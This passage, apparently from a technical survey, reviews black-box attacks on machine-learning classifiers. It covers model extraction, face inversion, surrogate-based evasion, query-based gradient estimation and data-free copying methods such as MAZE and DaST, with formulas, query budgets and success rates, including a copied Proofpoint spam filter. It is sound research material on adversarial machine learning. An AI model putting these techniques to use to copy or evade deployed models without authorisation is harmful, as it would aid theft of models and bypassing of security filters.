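$$\ln\frac{f_i(x)}{f_j(x)}=(w_i-w_j)\cdot x+(b_i-b_j)$$

This is again a linear equation. With precise enough answers, 10,305 well-chosen queries determine all the differences between the 40 sets of weights, and only these differences affect the output. That is half as many queries as it takes to estimate one gradient, and a quarter of the number Tramèr and colleagues used. An attacker who tries to invert this model directly therefore uses more queries in the first step than an exact copy requires.

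Tramèr and colleagues describe their system as underdetermined, with 41,216 equations for 412,160 unknowns. But they also report 41,216 queries, and each answer contains 39 independent confidences. Counting each confidence as an equation gives about 1.6 million equations, which is more than enough.

An attacker can make a useful copy even with too few equations to determine the target's weights. Many sets of weights will fit the answers, but any that fit exactly can differ from the target's only in ways that none of the queries detected. If ordinary inputs hardly vary in those ways either, the copy will still give nearly the right answers. Inversion needs even less accuracy, because people can recognise a face even when many of its pixels are slightly wrong.

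The inversion step was unusually easy as well. In a softmax model, the gradient of the confidence for person $k$ is

$$\nabla_x f_k=f_k\Big(w_k-\sum_j f_j w_j\Big)$$

Each step adds some of person $k$'s weights to the image and subtracts a weighted average of everyone's. Laid out as pixels, person $k$'s weights already form a rough picture of what distinguishes this face from the others, so the attack only has to recover it.

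A deep network has no such picture in its weights, and its gradient at one input is a poor guide to its gradient elsewhere. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* points out that plain gradient search on a deep network can easily get stuck at a poor solution. By 2023, researchers had begun to invert deep networks through surrogates, but *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* (Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos, 2023) still described black-box attacks as producing poor reconstructions and needing too much time or too many queries.

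Extraction also gets harder when the model has even one small hidden layer. For a softmax model with 530 unknowns, one query per unknown produced a copy that matched the target on every tested input. For a network trained on the same data, with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, the same rate produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test data and 97.2% of random inputs. The fitting procedure can converge to weights that don't reproduce the target, and Tramèr and colleagues needed five queries per unknown to get above 99.9% agreement on both. At that rate, a network with ten million weights would require 50 million queries.

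A copy may also lack some of what makes white-box access useful. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a decision tree trained on survey answers, trying to guess which respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner. Their "yes" guesses were right 85.7% of the time with black-box access and every time with white-box access. The white-box attack did better because the published tree included counts of how many training examples had followed each branch, which a copy could lack even if it reproduced all of the tree's predictions.

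Tramèr and colleagues also proposed using a copy for evasion, but they didn't test this. They thought that extraction was probably harder than evasion. If so, an evasion attacker might succeed with a much rougher copy than the ones they built.

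## 2016 to 2019: surrogate models for evasion and why attacks transfer

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that a much rougher copy, trained using only hard labels, can be enough for evasion. One of their surrogates misread a third of handwritten digits, yet adversarial examples made on it fooled a commercially hosted model 79% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues had needed 108,200 labels to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. Papernot and colleagues, who did not try to recover the target's weights, trained useful surrogates with over 100,000 parameters on 2,000 labels.

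### Growing a training set from a few images

Earlier attackers who trained a surrogate needed their own large set of labelled data. Papernot and colleagues started with a handful of images, such as ten of each digit, and let the target do the labelling. The attacker queries the target for the label of each image, trains a surrogate $g$ on the answers, and then makes one new image from every image in the set. If the target gave image $x$ the label $c$, the new image is

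$$x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x g_c(x)\big)$$

where $g_c$ is the surrogate's confidence in class $c$ and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. Suppose that two pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.7 and the surrogate's gradient at them is 0.03 and −1.4. The new values are 0.3 and 0.6, because only the signs count. The attacker adds the new images to the old ones, queries the target for their labels, retrains the surrogate and repeats.

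The gradient here belongs to the surrogate, so computing it costs no queries. It points in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and Papernot and colleagues reasoned that labels are most informative there. They also tried querying the target on random noise, but surrogates trained on the answers failed to learn the task, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. (Random inputs had worked well for Tramèr and colleagues, whose targets were much simpler.)

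The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The attacker can slow this growth by extending only a random selection of the images in later rounds. With three normal rounds followed by three that add 400 images each, the total is 2,000 queries. The attacker can also switch the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, partly because repeated steps in one direction push pixels past their permitted range. After nine rounds without the cap on new images, one surrogate's agreement with its target was 89% with sign switching and 78% without it.

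### Three hosted models

To test the attack, Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, each of which trained a classifier for them without letting them see its weights. They then attacked these classifiers as outsiders and told the three companies about the results.

Papernot and colleagues trained two surrogates to attack MetaMind's model, which was 94.97% accurate. They started one from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates were 81.20% and 67.00% accurate. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to 10,000 test images, using the surrogates' gradients and a step of $\varepsilon=0.3$. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the examples made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second. The paper reports that starting from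 100 images takes 6,400 queries, and by the same formula, starting from 150 images took 9,600.

For Amazon and Google, they compared a neural network and a logistic regression as surrogates, starting from 100 images each time. The table shows how often the target misclassified the adversarial examples, again with $\varepsilon=0.3$.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
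|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, which may be why the simpler surrogate did better after 800 queries. Those queries were enough to attack all 10,000 images.

These rates include images that the targets would have misclassified without the attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. They also depend heavily on the size of the change. A step of 0.3 moves pixels by almost a third of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit readable but is easy to notice. On a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the misclassification rate rose from 22% at $\varepsilon=0.25$ to 85% at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

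The attackers also knew a good deal about the task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that Papernot and colleagues had chosen the training and test data themselves. Liu and colleagues fooled Clarifai's image classifier without knowing the company's model, training data or list of labels. They used public models as surrogates, so they didn't need to send queries to train one.

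### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how well an adversarial example made on a surrogate will transfer to the target. Write $a$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and $b$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss there. The attacker knows only $b$, and moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If the target's loss is close to linear over this distance, it rises by about

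$$\Delta L\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{b\cdot a}{\|b\|}=\varepsilon\,\|a\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a target gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.1 × 5 × 0.96 = 0.48 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0.1 × 5 × 0 = 0 |

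The first row shows the damage a white-box attacker would do. With a surrogate gradient of (4, 3), the black-box attacker loses only 4% of that damage, but with (4, −3) the attack has no effect on the target, however well it works on the surrogate. The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference, since (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3). Doubling the length of the target's gradient doubles the damage from any surrogate gradient that isn't perpendicular to it.

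The fast gradient sign method limits the change to each pixel instead of the total distance, so the arithmetic is slightly different. The surrogate gradient (4, 3) has the same signs as the target's gradient (3, 4), so the attacker makes the same change as a white-box attacker, and the loss rises by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. A surrogate gradient of (4, −3) has the right sign for the first pixel but the wrong sign for the second, which affects the loss more. The loss therefore changes by 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.1, and the target becomes slightly more confident in the right answer. Papernot and colleagues had already found that the signs of their surrogates' gradients matched the target's more often than chance, mostly for pixels near the centre of the image, where the digit is. The match improved as the surrogate's training went on.

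Liu and colleagues compared five large image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found their gradients almost perpendicular to one another, yet 61% to 95% of the adversarial examples made on one network fooled another. This seems at first to contradict the account above, but the size of the changes may partly explain it. The changes averaged about 23 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Changes of less than 2 were enough to fool the network they were made on, but these examples transferred poorly. If the cosine between two networks' gradients were 0.05, for instance, a step twenty times as long would make up for the poor alignment, provided the loss stayed linear.

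Over such distances, however, the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide. Liu and colleagues instead explained transfer by the networks' decision boundaries, which lay in similar places although the gradients did not line up. This also fits the fact that targeted attacks made on one network almost never transferred with the intended label, because a targeted attack has to move the image into one particular region, not just out of the correct one. Many more targeted attacks transferred when Liu and colleagues optimised each image against several networks at once.

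Papernot and colleagues found a case where a surrogate did better than the target's own gradient, which the linear estimate implies is impossible. They trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, a common defence, using steps of 0.15, then attacked it with a step of 0.3. Examples made with the classifier's own gradient fooled it 10% of the time, while examples made on a surrogate fooled it 39% of the time. The defence had made the classifier's gradient misleading without moving its boundaries far enough from the inputs, and the surrogate, trained only on labels, did not share that gradient. When they used steps of 0.3 in training, the surrogate's examples succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

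### Testing the estimate

Demontis and colleagues tested their estimate on handwritten eights and nines. They trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regressions, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests, each in a simple and a complex version. They controlled complexity, meaning a classifier's freedom to fit the training data, with settings such as a penalty on large weights. Each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900 with their true labels. The attackers never queried the target. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

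They first looked at the size of the target's gradient, using white-box attacks. For every kind of classifier except random forests, which have no gradient, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool than the complex one. This relationship did not hold across different kinds of classifier. The complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool.

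Next, they measured the cosine between each surrogate's gradient and each target's. When the cosine was higher, the changes that fooled the surrogate were more like those that fooled the target, and attacks made with the surrogate came closer to the success of a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. However, an outsider can't use this measure to choose a surrogate, because computing it requires the target's gradient.

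An attacker can choose how complex the surrogate is. Demontis and colleagues found that the simple version of each classifier generally made the better surrogate. They explain this by how much a surrogate's loss depends on the particular images it was trained on. To measure this, they trained each surrogate on ten different samples and compared how much the loss at the same input varied. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that move when the sample changes, so a peak that an attack climbs on the surrogate may not exist at the same place in the target. A simple model has broader peaks that more models share. However, attacks on a simple surrogate require larger changes to the image, because the nearest peak is further away.

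Attacks built on the simple surrogates transferred almost as well with 20% of the surrogate data (1,180 images) as with all of it, so a small amount of suitable data can replace both the target's training set and any access to the target. Results were similar for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. The main difference was that random forests, which had been easy to fool on digits, resisted these attacks much better. An attack on digits changes nearly every pixel slightly and so usually affects every tree in the forest, whereas adding a few features leaves many trees unaffected.

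These experiments show that alignment and transfer are correlated, but the classifiers also differed in other ways. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) changed the alignment deliberately. They trained 16 pairs of small digit networks, adding a training goal that made the two networks' gradients parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) extended the idea to VGG-16, a large ImageNet network. Adversarial examples from every other network tested were less effective against a version trained to have misaligned gradients than against the ordinary one.

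It is less clear why separately trained models should have similar weaknesses. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse, and that different models learn the same ones. If so, an attacker could fool many networks with one plan, which is the case in which Głuch and Urbanke's theory guarantees almost no protection. Another survey, *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites experiments in which transfer sometimes failed, so an attack that fools one vulnerable model won't necessarily fool another.

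### Agreement on labels is a weak guide

A copy can agree with the target on every natural input and still be useless for evasion. Suppose that in every available photograph, foxes have pointed ears and bushy tails and dogs have neither. The target classifies by the ears alone, and the copy has learned to classify by the tail alone. They give the same label to every photograph, so the copy's fidelity is 100%. But their gradients are perpendicular, and an attacker who uses the copy will alter the tail, which has no effect on the target's output. Querying the target on more photographs of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Querying it on a picture of a fox with an altered tail would, and Papernot and colleagues' method can produce such pictures because it changes whatever features the copy relies on.

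Conversely, a copy of a linear spam filter can mislabel many messages because one of its weights is wrong, and still lead to the smallest change that gets a message past the original filter.

The evidence from real surrogates is mixed. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, because a traffic-sign surrogate with 60% accuracy did as well as two with 71%. Their comparison of nine surrogates for one digit classifier, with $\varepsilon=0.4$, gives a different impression:

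| Surrogates | Accuracy | Examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the target (1) | 83% | 76% |
| Other networks with convolutional layers (5) | 75–79% | 61–66% |
| Networks without convolutional layers (3) | 69–71% | 43–54% |

Convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detectors across an image. Across all nine surrogates, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88, but within the middle group, the more accurate surrogates did no better than the others. The correlation may therefore reflect how closely each surrogate's architecture resembled the target's, rather than accuracy itself.

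Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a surrogate's accuracy can stay about the same while its adversarial examples transfer less often. When they made the new training images with steps of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the surrogate's accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, but the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target at $\varepsilon=0.25$ fell from 22% to 11%.

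For evasion, it makes sense to train the surrogate on inputs close to those the attacker wants to change. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) did this by adding random noise to those inputs and fitting the surrogate to the target's raw scores. Some later attacks also updated the surrogate during the attack, and others replaced the starting images with a query generator.

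It remains unclear how much Papernot and colleagues gained from querying the target. They did not compare their surrogates with ones trained on the same kind of images with ordinary labels, and Demontis and colleagues showed that attacks built on such surrogates can transfer well. An attacker with no labelled data needs the target's answers to train a surrogate. If the attacker already has labelled data, extraction helps evasion only to the extent that it produces a better surrogate than that data alone would.

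### A copied email filter

In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), Pearce and Landers released a copy of a spam-scoring model from Proofpoint, an email security company. They had trained the copy on scores that Proofpoint's product disclosed. According to NIST's official record of the vulnerability, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could use such a copy to write emails that receive better scores from the real filter. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, also reports that the researchers used what they learned to get past the live system.

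In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected all versions of its email product but disputed its severity, rating it 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the company said most customers also ran a newer engine that this method could not copy. The case confirms that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter, but none of these records gives the number of emails tested or the share that got through, so its success rate cannot be compared with those for MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

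Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, discuss this case and a similar test in which Kaspersky researchers used a surrogate to evade their own company's malware detector. In both, the target answered as many queries as the researchers needed, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that evasion researchers too often take this for granted. They also cite a study of a deployed phishing detector. The makers of some pages it processed had deliberately altered them, but they relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none used a published adversarial attack.

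## 2017 to 2022: gradient estimation passes from evasion to extraction and back

An attacker without a good surrogate can still estimate the target's gradient by comparing the target's outputs on nearby queries, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015 to reconstruct faces. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used such estimates to evade large image classifiers. In 2020, two research groups used them to copy classifiers without any real images, and others later used such copies to make adversarial examples.

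### One pixel value at a time

Write $L(x)$ for the loss that the attacker computes from the target's answer to $x$, and $e_i$ for a change of 1 to pixel value $i$ and nothing else. For a small step $h$,

$$L(x+he_i)\approx L(x)+h\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}+\frac{h^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

A step down gives the same expression with the sign of the middle term reversed. Subtracting one from the other cancels the first and last terms, and dividing by $2h$ leaves the slope:

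$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

This central difference takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. A forward difference compares every step up with the same query at $x$. It takes 3,073 queries, but the last term no longer cancels, so the estimate is less accurate.

Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 268,203 values. Estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack can take hundreds of steps. They therefore updated each small batch of pixel values as soon as they had estimated its gradient, starting with the most important pixels. The attack was about as effective as a leading white-box attack and much more effective than attacks through surrogates. It still needed a huge number of queries, which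 *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) attributes to estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time.

### All the pixels at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every pixel at once, in a random direction $u$. Two queries then give the slope of the loss along $u$. Multiplying $u$ by this slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over $m$ directions improves it. If the image has $d$ values and each $u$ has length 1, the estimate is

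$$\hat g=\frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+hu_i)-L(x-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

The factor $d$ is there because a random direction captures, on average, only a $d$-th of the gradient. Here are three estimates for an image with two pixel values, when the true gradient is (3, 4):

| Direction | Slope along it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | (−1.68, 2.24) |

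The first two estimates average to exactly (3, 4). The third has the wrong sign for the first pixel value, but a small step along it still raises the loss. A small step along any such estimate does so unless its direction is perpendicular to the gradient, because the attacker reverses any direction in which the loss falls.

A single estimate is very noisy when an image has thousands of pixel values. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}=0.018$. By the linear estimate of Demontis and colleagues, a step along that direction raises the loss by about 2% as much as the same size step along the true gradient. Averaging over $m$ directions multiplies the cosine by about $\sqrt m$ as long as $m$ is much smaller than $d$, so ten directions give 0.057.

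Ilyas and colleagues used the sign of each entry in their gradient estimates to take many small steps, as in the standard white-box procedure. They attacked Inception-v3, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class for each image and changing each pixel value by at most 0.05.

| What the target returns | Images | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confidences | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
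| Top label and its confidence | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2,700,000 |

When the attacker could see the confidence for every class, the median attack used about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel. The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues may explain why such poor estimates are good enough. If all the weights have the same magnitude and the attacker changes each of the 268,203 input values by 0.05, with only 51% of the changes in the right direction, the score still rises by about 268 times that magnitude.

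When the target model returns only its top label and that label's confidence, an attacker who starts from the original photograph can't see the confidence for the wrong class they want. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the wrong class and moved it towards the original in stages, raising the confidence for that class along the way so that it remained the top label.

When the classifier returns only labels, the attack replaces the confidence with the share of slightly perturbed copies of the image that still receive the wrong label. This share is close to 1 when the image is well inside the wrong class and falls near the boundary, so the attack can follow its slope. However, each measurement takes many queries. At \$2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Clarifai then charged for one of its classifiers, the median attack would cost about \$28 per image with all the confidences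 and about \$6,500 with labels alone.

Attacks that accept any wrong class soon needed far fewer queries. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) collected the published results of 20 recent black-box attacks. The method in *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, which also gets curvature information from the queries it uses to estimate the gradient, fooled Inception-v3 on 97% of images with an average of 582 queries. Another, the Square attack, needed 197 queries for a 99.7% success rate. It estimates no gradient, but adds coloured squares at random places and keeps those that increase the target's error.

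### A generator that looks for disagreement

An extraction attacker needs suitable inputs for the target to label, and random noise is often useless. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise, and a copy trained on the resulting labels had 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes.

MAZE and a similar attack by Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, train a query generator $G$ to make the inputs. It turns random numbers $z$ into an image on which the target $f$ and the copy $g$ disagree as much as possible. The copy then learns to agree with the target on such images, and the generator has to find new disagreements:

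$$\min_g\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell\big(f(G(z)),\,g(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures disagreement. The scheme comes from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large model trains a smaller one to imitate it. Owners who no longer had the training data had already used generators in this way, but they could compute the large model's gradient.

An extraction attacker can't, and training the generator requires it. By the chain rule, the effect of the generator's weights $\theta$ on the disagreement is

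$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

The attacker owns the generator, so backpropagation gives the second factor exactly. The attacker estimates the first factor, which depends on the target, from queries in random directions, as in evasion. Both attacks use forward differences, so $m$ directions take $m+1$ queries. Estimating the effect of the weights directly would be much harder, because a generator has millions of weights, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values.

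Each round of MAZE begins with 128 generated images. The attacker queries the target with each image and with ten slightly changed versions of it, then updates the generator. Next, the generator makes five new batches of 128 images, and the copy trains on the target's outputs for them. The copy also retrains on ten batches of old outputs, which requires no queries and raised its accuracy by 7.3% on average. A round therefore takes $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries, and the full budget of 30 million allows about 14,600 rounds.

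The two papers measure disagreement differently. Kariyappa and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k f_k\log(f_k/g_k)$, which is zero when all the confidences match. Truong and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. Suppose that there are two classes and the target's answer is (0.8, 0.2):

| Copy's answer | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Sum of logit differences |
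|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 1.386 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.007 | 0.288 |

As the copy improves, the divergence falls by a factor of 28, while the sum of absolute differences falls by a factor of less than 5. When the two models nearly agree, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so its slope shrinks with the error and gives the generator almost no gradient to train on. The slope of the absolute difference doesn't shrink like this.

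The target returns confidences, so Truong and colleagues must first recover its logits. The logarithm of each confidence equals the logit minus an amount shared by all classes. The logits of the networks they tested average almost zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each logarithm recovers the logits almost exactly.

### What the copies achieved

Kariyappa and colleagues tested MAZE on four datasets of small images. They compared it with random noise and with Papernot and colleagues' method of growing a training set, which they started with 100 of the target's training images.

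| Images | Target's accuracy | MAZE | Papernot and colleagues' method | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 91.0% | 82.9% | 62.7% | 37.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 94.3% | 17.2% | 77.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 88.3% | 12.8% | 18.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 89.9% | 25.1% | 10.0% |

The older method used only about 6,400 queries, compared with 30 million for MAZE, but Kariyappa and colleagues found that more rounds didn't help. Its new images stay too close to the ones it starts from. However, Papernot and colleagues designed the method to produce surrogates for evasion, and a surrogate with low accuracy may still work for that.

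Truong and colleagues' copies reached 95.2% accuracy on house numbers after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. On CIFAR-10, the copies reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the target. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 76.7%, and using the logarithms of the confidences without the correction gave 73.2%.

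Truong and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAZE from its description, after being refused the code, but reached only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. Their different target and budget of 20 million queries hardly seem enough to explain a gap of 44 points. They warn that their own method can also be sensitive to its settings, and their budgets exclude the queries spent choosing those settings. A real attacker, who would have to find good settings on an unfamiliar target, might need several times as many queries.

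Noise in the gradient estimates was a smaller problem. Kariyappa and colleagues repeated their attack using the target's true gradient, and with 1.25 to 20 million queries the copies were only 3.8% more accurate on average. With 30 million queries, the difference was negligible.

Truong and colleagues estimated the gradient from a single random direction per image. This leaves five of every seven queries for training the copy, compared with five of every 16 with ten directions. The copy reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Each estimate gives the generator little information beyond which of two opposite directions is better. But when they reversed half of the estimates at random, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy, so this information was essential. Most of the error in the estimates probably cancels out, because the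 generator accumulates estimates from 256 images per round over about 11,000 rounds.

Kariyappa and colleagues found that the best number of directions depended on the task. One was enough for images of clothing and house numbers, but ten worked better than one or 20 on CIFAR-10.

### The value of related images

Truong and colleagues also measured how well an attacker can do with real images that don't match the classifier's training data. They queried the CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 95.5% accurate, with images from three other collections.

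| Queries | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes) | 93.5% |
| Generated images, 20 million queries | 88.1% |
| House numbers | at most 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits | at most 37.2% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of photographs, so this attacker was unusually lucky. Photographs of house numbers are also small and in colour, but they rarely show anything that helps to tell a cat from a dog. The choice of queries matters less when the task is easier. Querying the house-number classifier with random noise alone produced a copy with over 84% accuracy.

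When Kariyappa and colleagues sent each of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images to their target once, the result was less impressive, with the copy reaching 82.6%. MAZE scored seven points higher but used 600 times as many queries. An attacker who can download related images therefore has little reason to work without any, unless queries are almost free.

Even a few real images can save many queries. Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the target's training images and added a third network, which learns to distinguish these images from generated ones. The generator must then make images that look real and also cause the target and its copy to disagree. This lowered the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on traffic signs. Training the third network takes computing time but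 no queries to the target.

### Surrogates made without real images

Generators were first used for evasion at about the same time as for extraction. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), published slightly before MAZE, uses one to train a surrogate, which is then used to craft adversarial examples. As in MAZE, the generator is trained to produce images on which the target and the surrogate disagree, but it is also trained to produce images of whichever class the attacker requests. Otherwise it might produce only a few classes, and the surrogate would learn nothing about the others. Zhou and colleagues check the class with the surrogate's prediction instead of the target's, reasoning that the two become more alike during training. They describe no gradient estimation.

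Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy of their surrogates and how often adversarial examples made on those surrogates fooled the target. As a baseline, they made examples on an ordinary network trained on real images with true labels. The table shows results for the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step. "Azure" is an example digit classifier from a tutorial for Microsoft's cloud service, which they deployed themselves.

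| Target | Answers | Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer from surrogate | Transfer from ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | confidences | 97.8% | 96.4% | 85.7% |
| MNIST | labels | 84.0% | 64.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | confidences | 25.2% | 59.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | labels | 20.4% | 28.4% | 59.2% |
| Azure | confidences | 79.4% | 96.4% | 66.3% |
| Azure | labels | 90.8% | 98.4% | 66.3% |

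On CIFAR-10, a surrogate that was wrong about three images in four was as useful for evasion as a network trained on the target's own training set. Its adversarial examples were on average 17% further from the originals, which gave it a slight advantage. Even so, this is stronger evidence than Papernot and colleagues had that adversarial examples made on a poor copy can transfer well. Within each task, though, examples from the more accurate surrogate transferred better.

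The surrogate's architecture mattered more than this. When Zhou and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network, replacing their ResNet-50 surrogate with VGG-13, a close relative of the target, raised the transfer rate from 59.7% to 93.1%. With ResNet-18, the rate was 31.7%. But no surrogate was best for every attack. The single-step version of the attack succeeded 39.6% of the time with ResNet-50 and 6.9% with VGG-13.

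Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *DST*, tried to remove the need to choose an architecture. Their surrogate learns which of its own layers to skip for a given target. It also learns to match the distances between the target's answers to different images, as well as the answers themselves. They compared it with DaST and with copies made by MAZE, which brought gradient estimation back to evasion by way of extraction. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 target and ResNet-34 surrogates, the transfer rates were:

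| Surrogate training | Basic iterative method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| MAZE | 62.9% | 50.1% |
| DST | 64.9% | 58.2% |

These two ways of making adversarial examples are very similar, since both take many small gradient steps, yet DaST does better than MAZE with one and worse with the other. In the MAZE paper's tests, MAZE produced far more accurate copies than DaST, so accuracy seems to have brought no consistent advantage here. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the surrogates they trained, so their results can't test this directly.

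Sun, Cheng and colleagues got much lower transfer rates from DaST in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (2022). They trained a VGG-13 surrogate for a VGG-16 target and measured 32.5% with projected gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues had reported 56.1% for the same pair of architectures. The two groups may have allowed perturbations of different sizes.

Sun and colleagues argue that the generated images of different classes should be more similar, whereas earlier methods had tried to make them more diverse. Their generator makes images close to the surrogate's decision boundary, spread over the borders between different classes, because such images best reveal how the target separates one class from another. They also gave the attacker 4,000 unrelated photographs, of birds or of places, and trained the generator to imitate them. Transfer rose to between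 75% and 78% with confidences, and was still 73% to 75% with labels alone. Querying the target with the photographs but no generator gave only about 22%, even with confidences.

### The price of starting from nothing

Mahmood and Rathbun concluded that transfer attacks succeeded less often than the best attacks that query the target directly. On CIFAR-10, they compared RayS, a direct attack that sees only labels, with a transfer attack whose surrogate learns from the target's training data. RayS succeeded 99.8% of the time, with an average of 793 queries per image, while the transfer attack succeeded 74% of the time. The highest success rate in their tables for DaST is 59.7%. They did not re-run any of these attacks, and they warn that success rates from papers with different rules may not be comparable. RayS could change every pixel value by 0.031, which allows a total straight-line distance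 of about 1.7, whereas DaST's changes averaged 1.18. Mahmood and Rathbun also list two of DaST's results for targeted attacks on MNIST as untargeted, which makes DaST look weaker than it was.

The number of queries needed for training is a clearer disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues used 20 million queries to train their surrogate for the Azure classifier, after which each adversarial example needed none. A direct attack that saw only labels always succeeded and took 671 queries per image, so 20 million queries would have been enough to alter almost 30,000 images directly, about three times the size of the MNIST test set. Wang and colleagues cut training to 9 million queries, still enough for about 13,000 direct attacks. Papernot and colleagues had needed between 800 and 6,400 queries to train useful surrogates for other digit classifiers, but they started with 100 suitable images.

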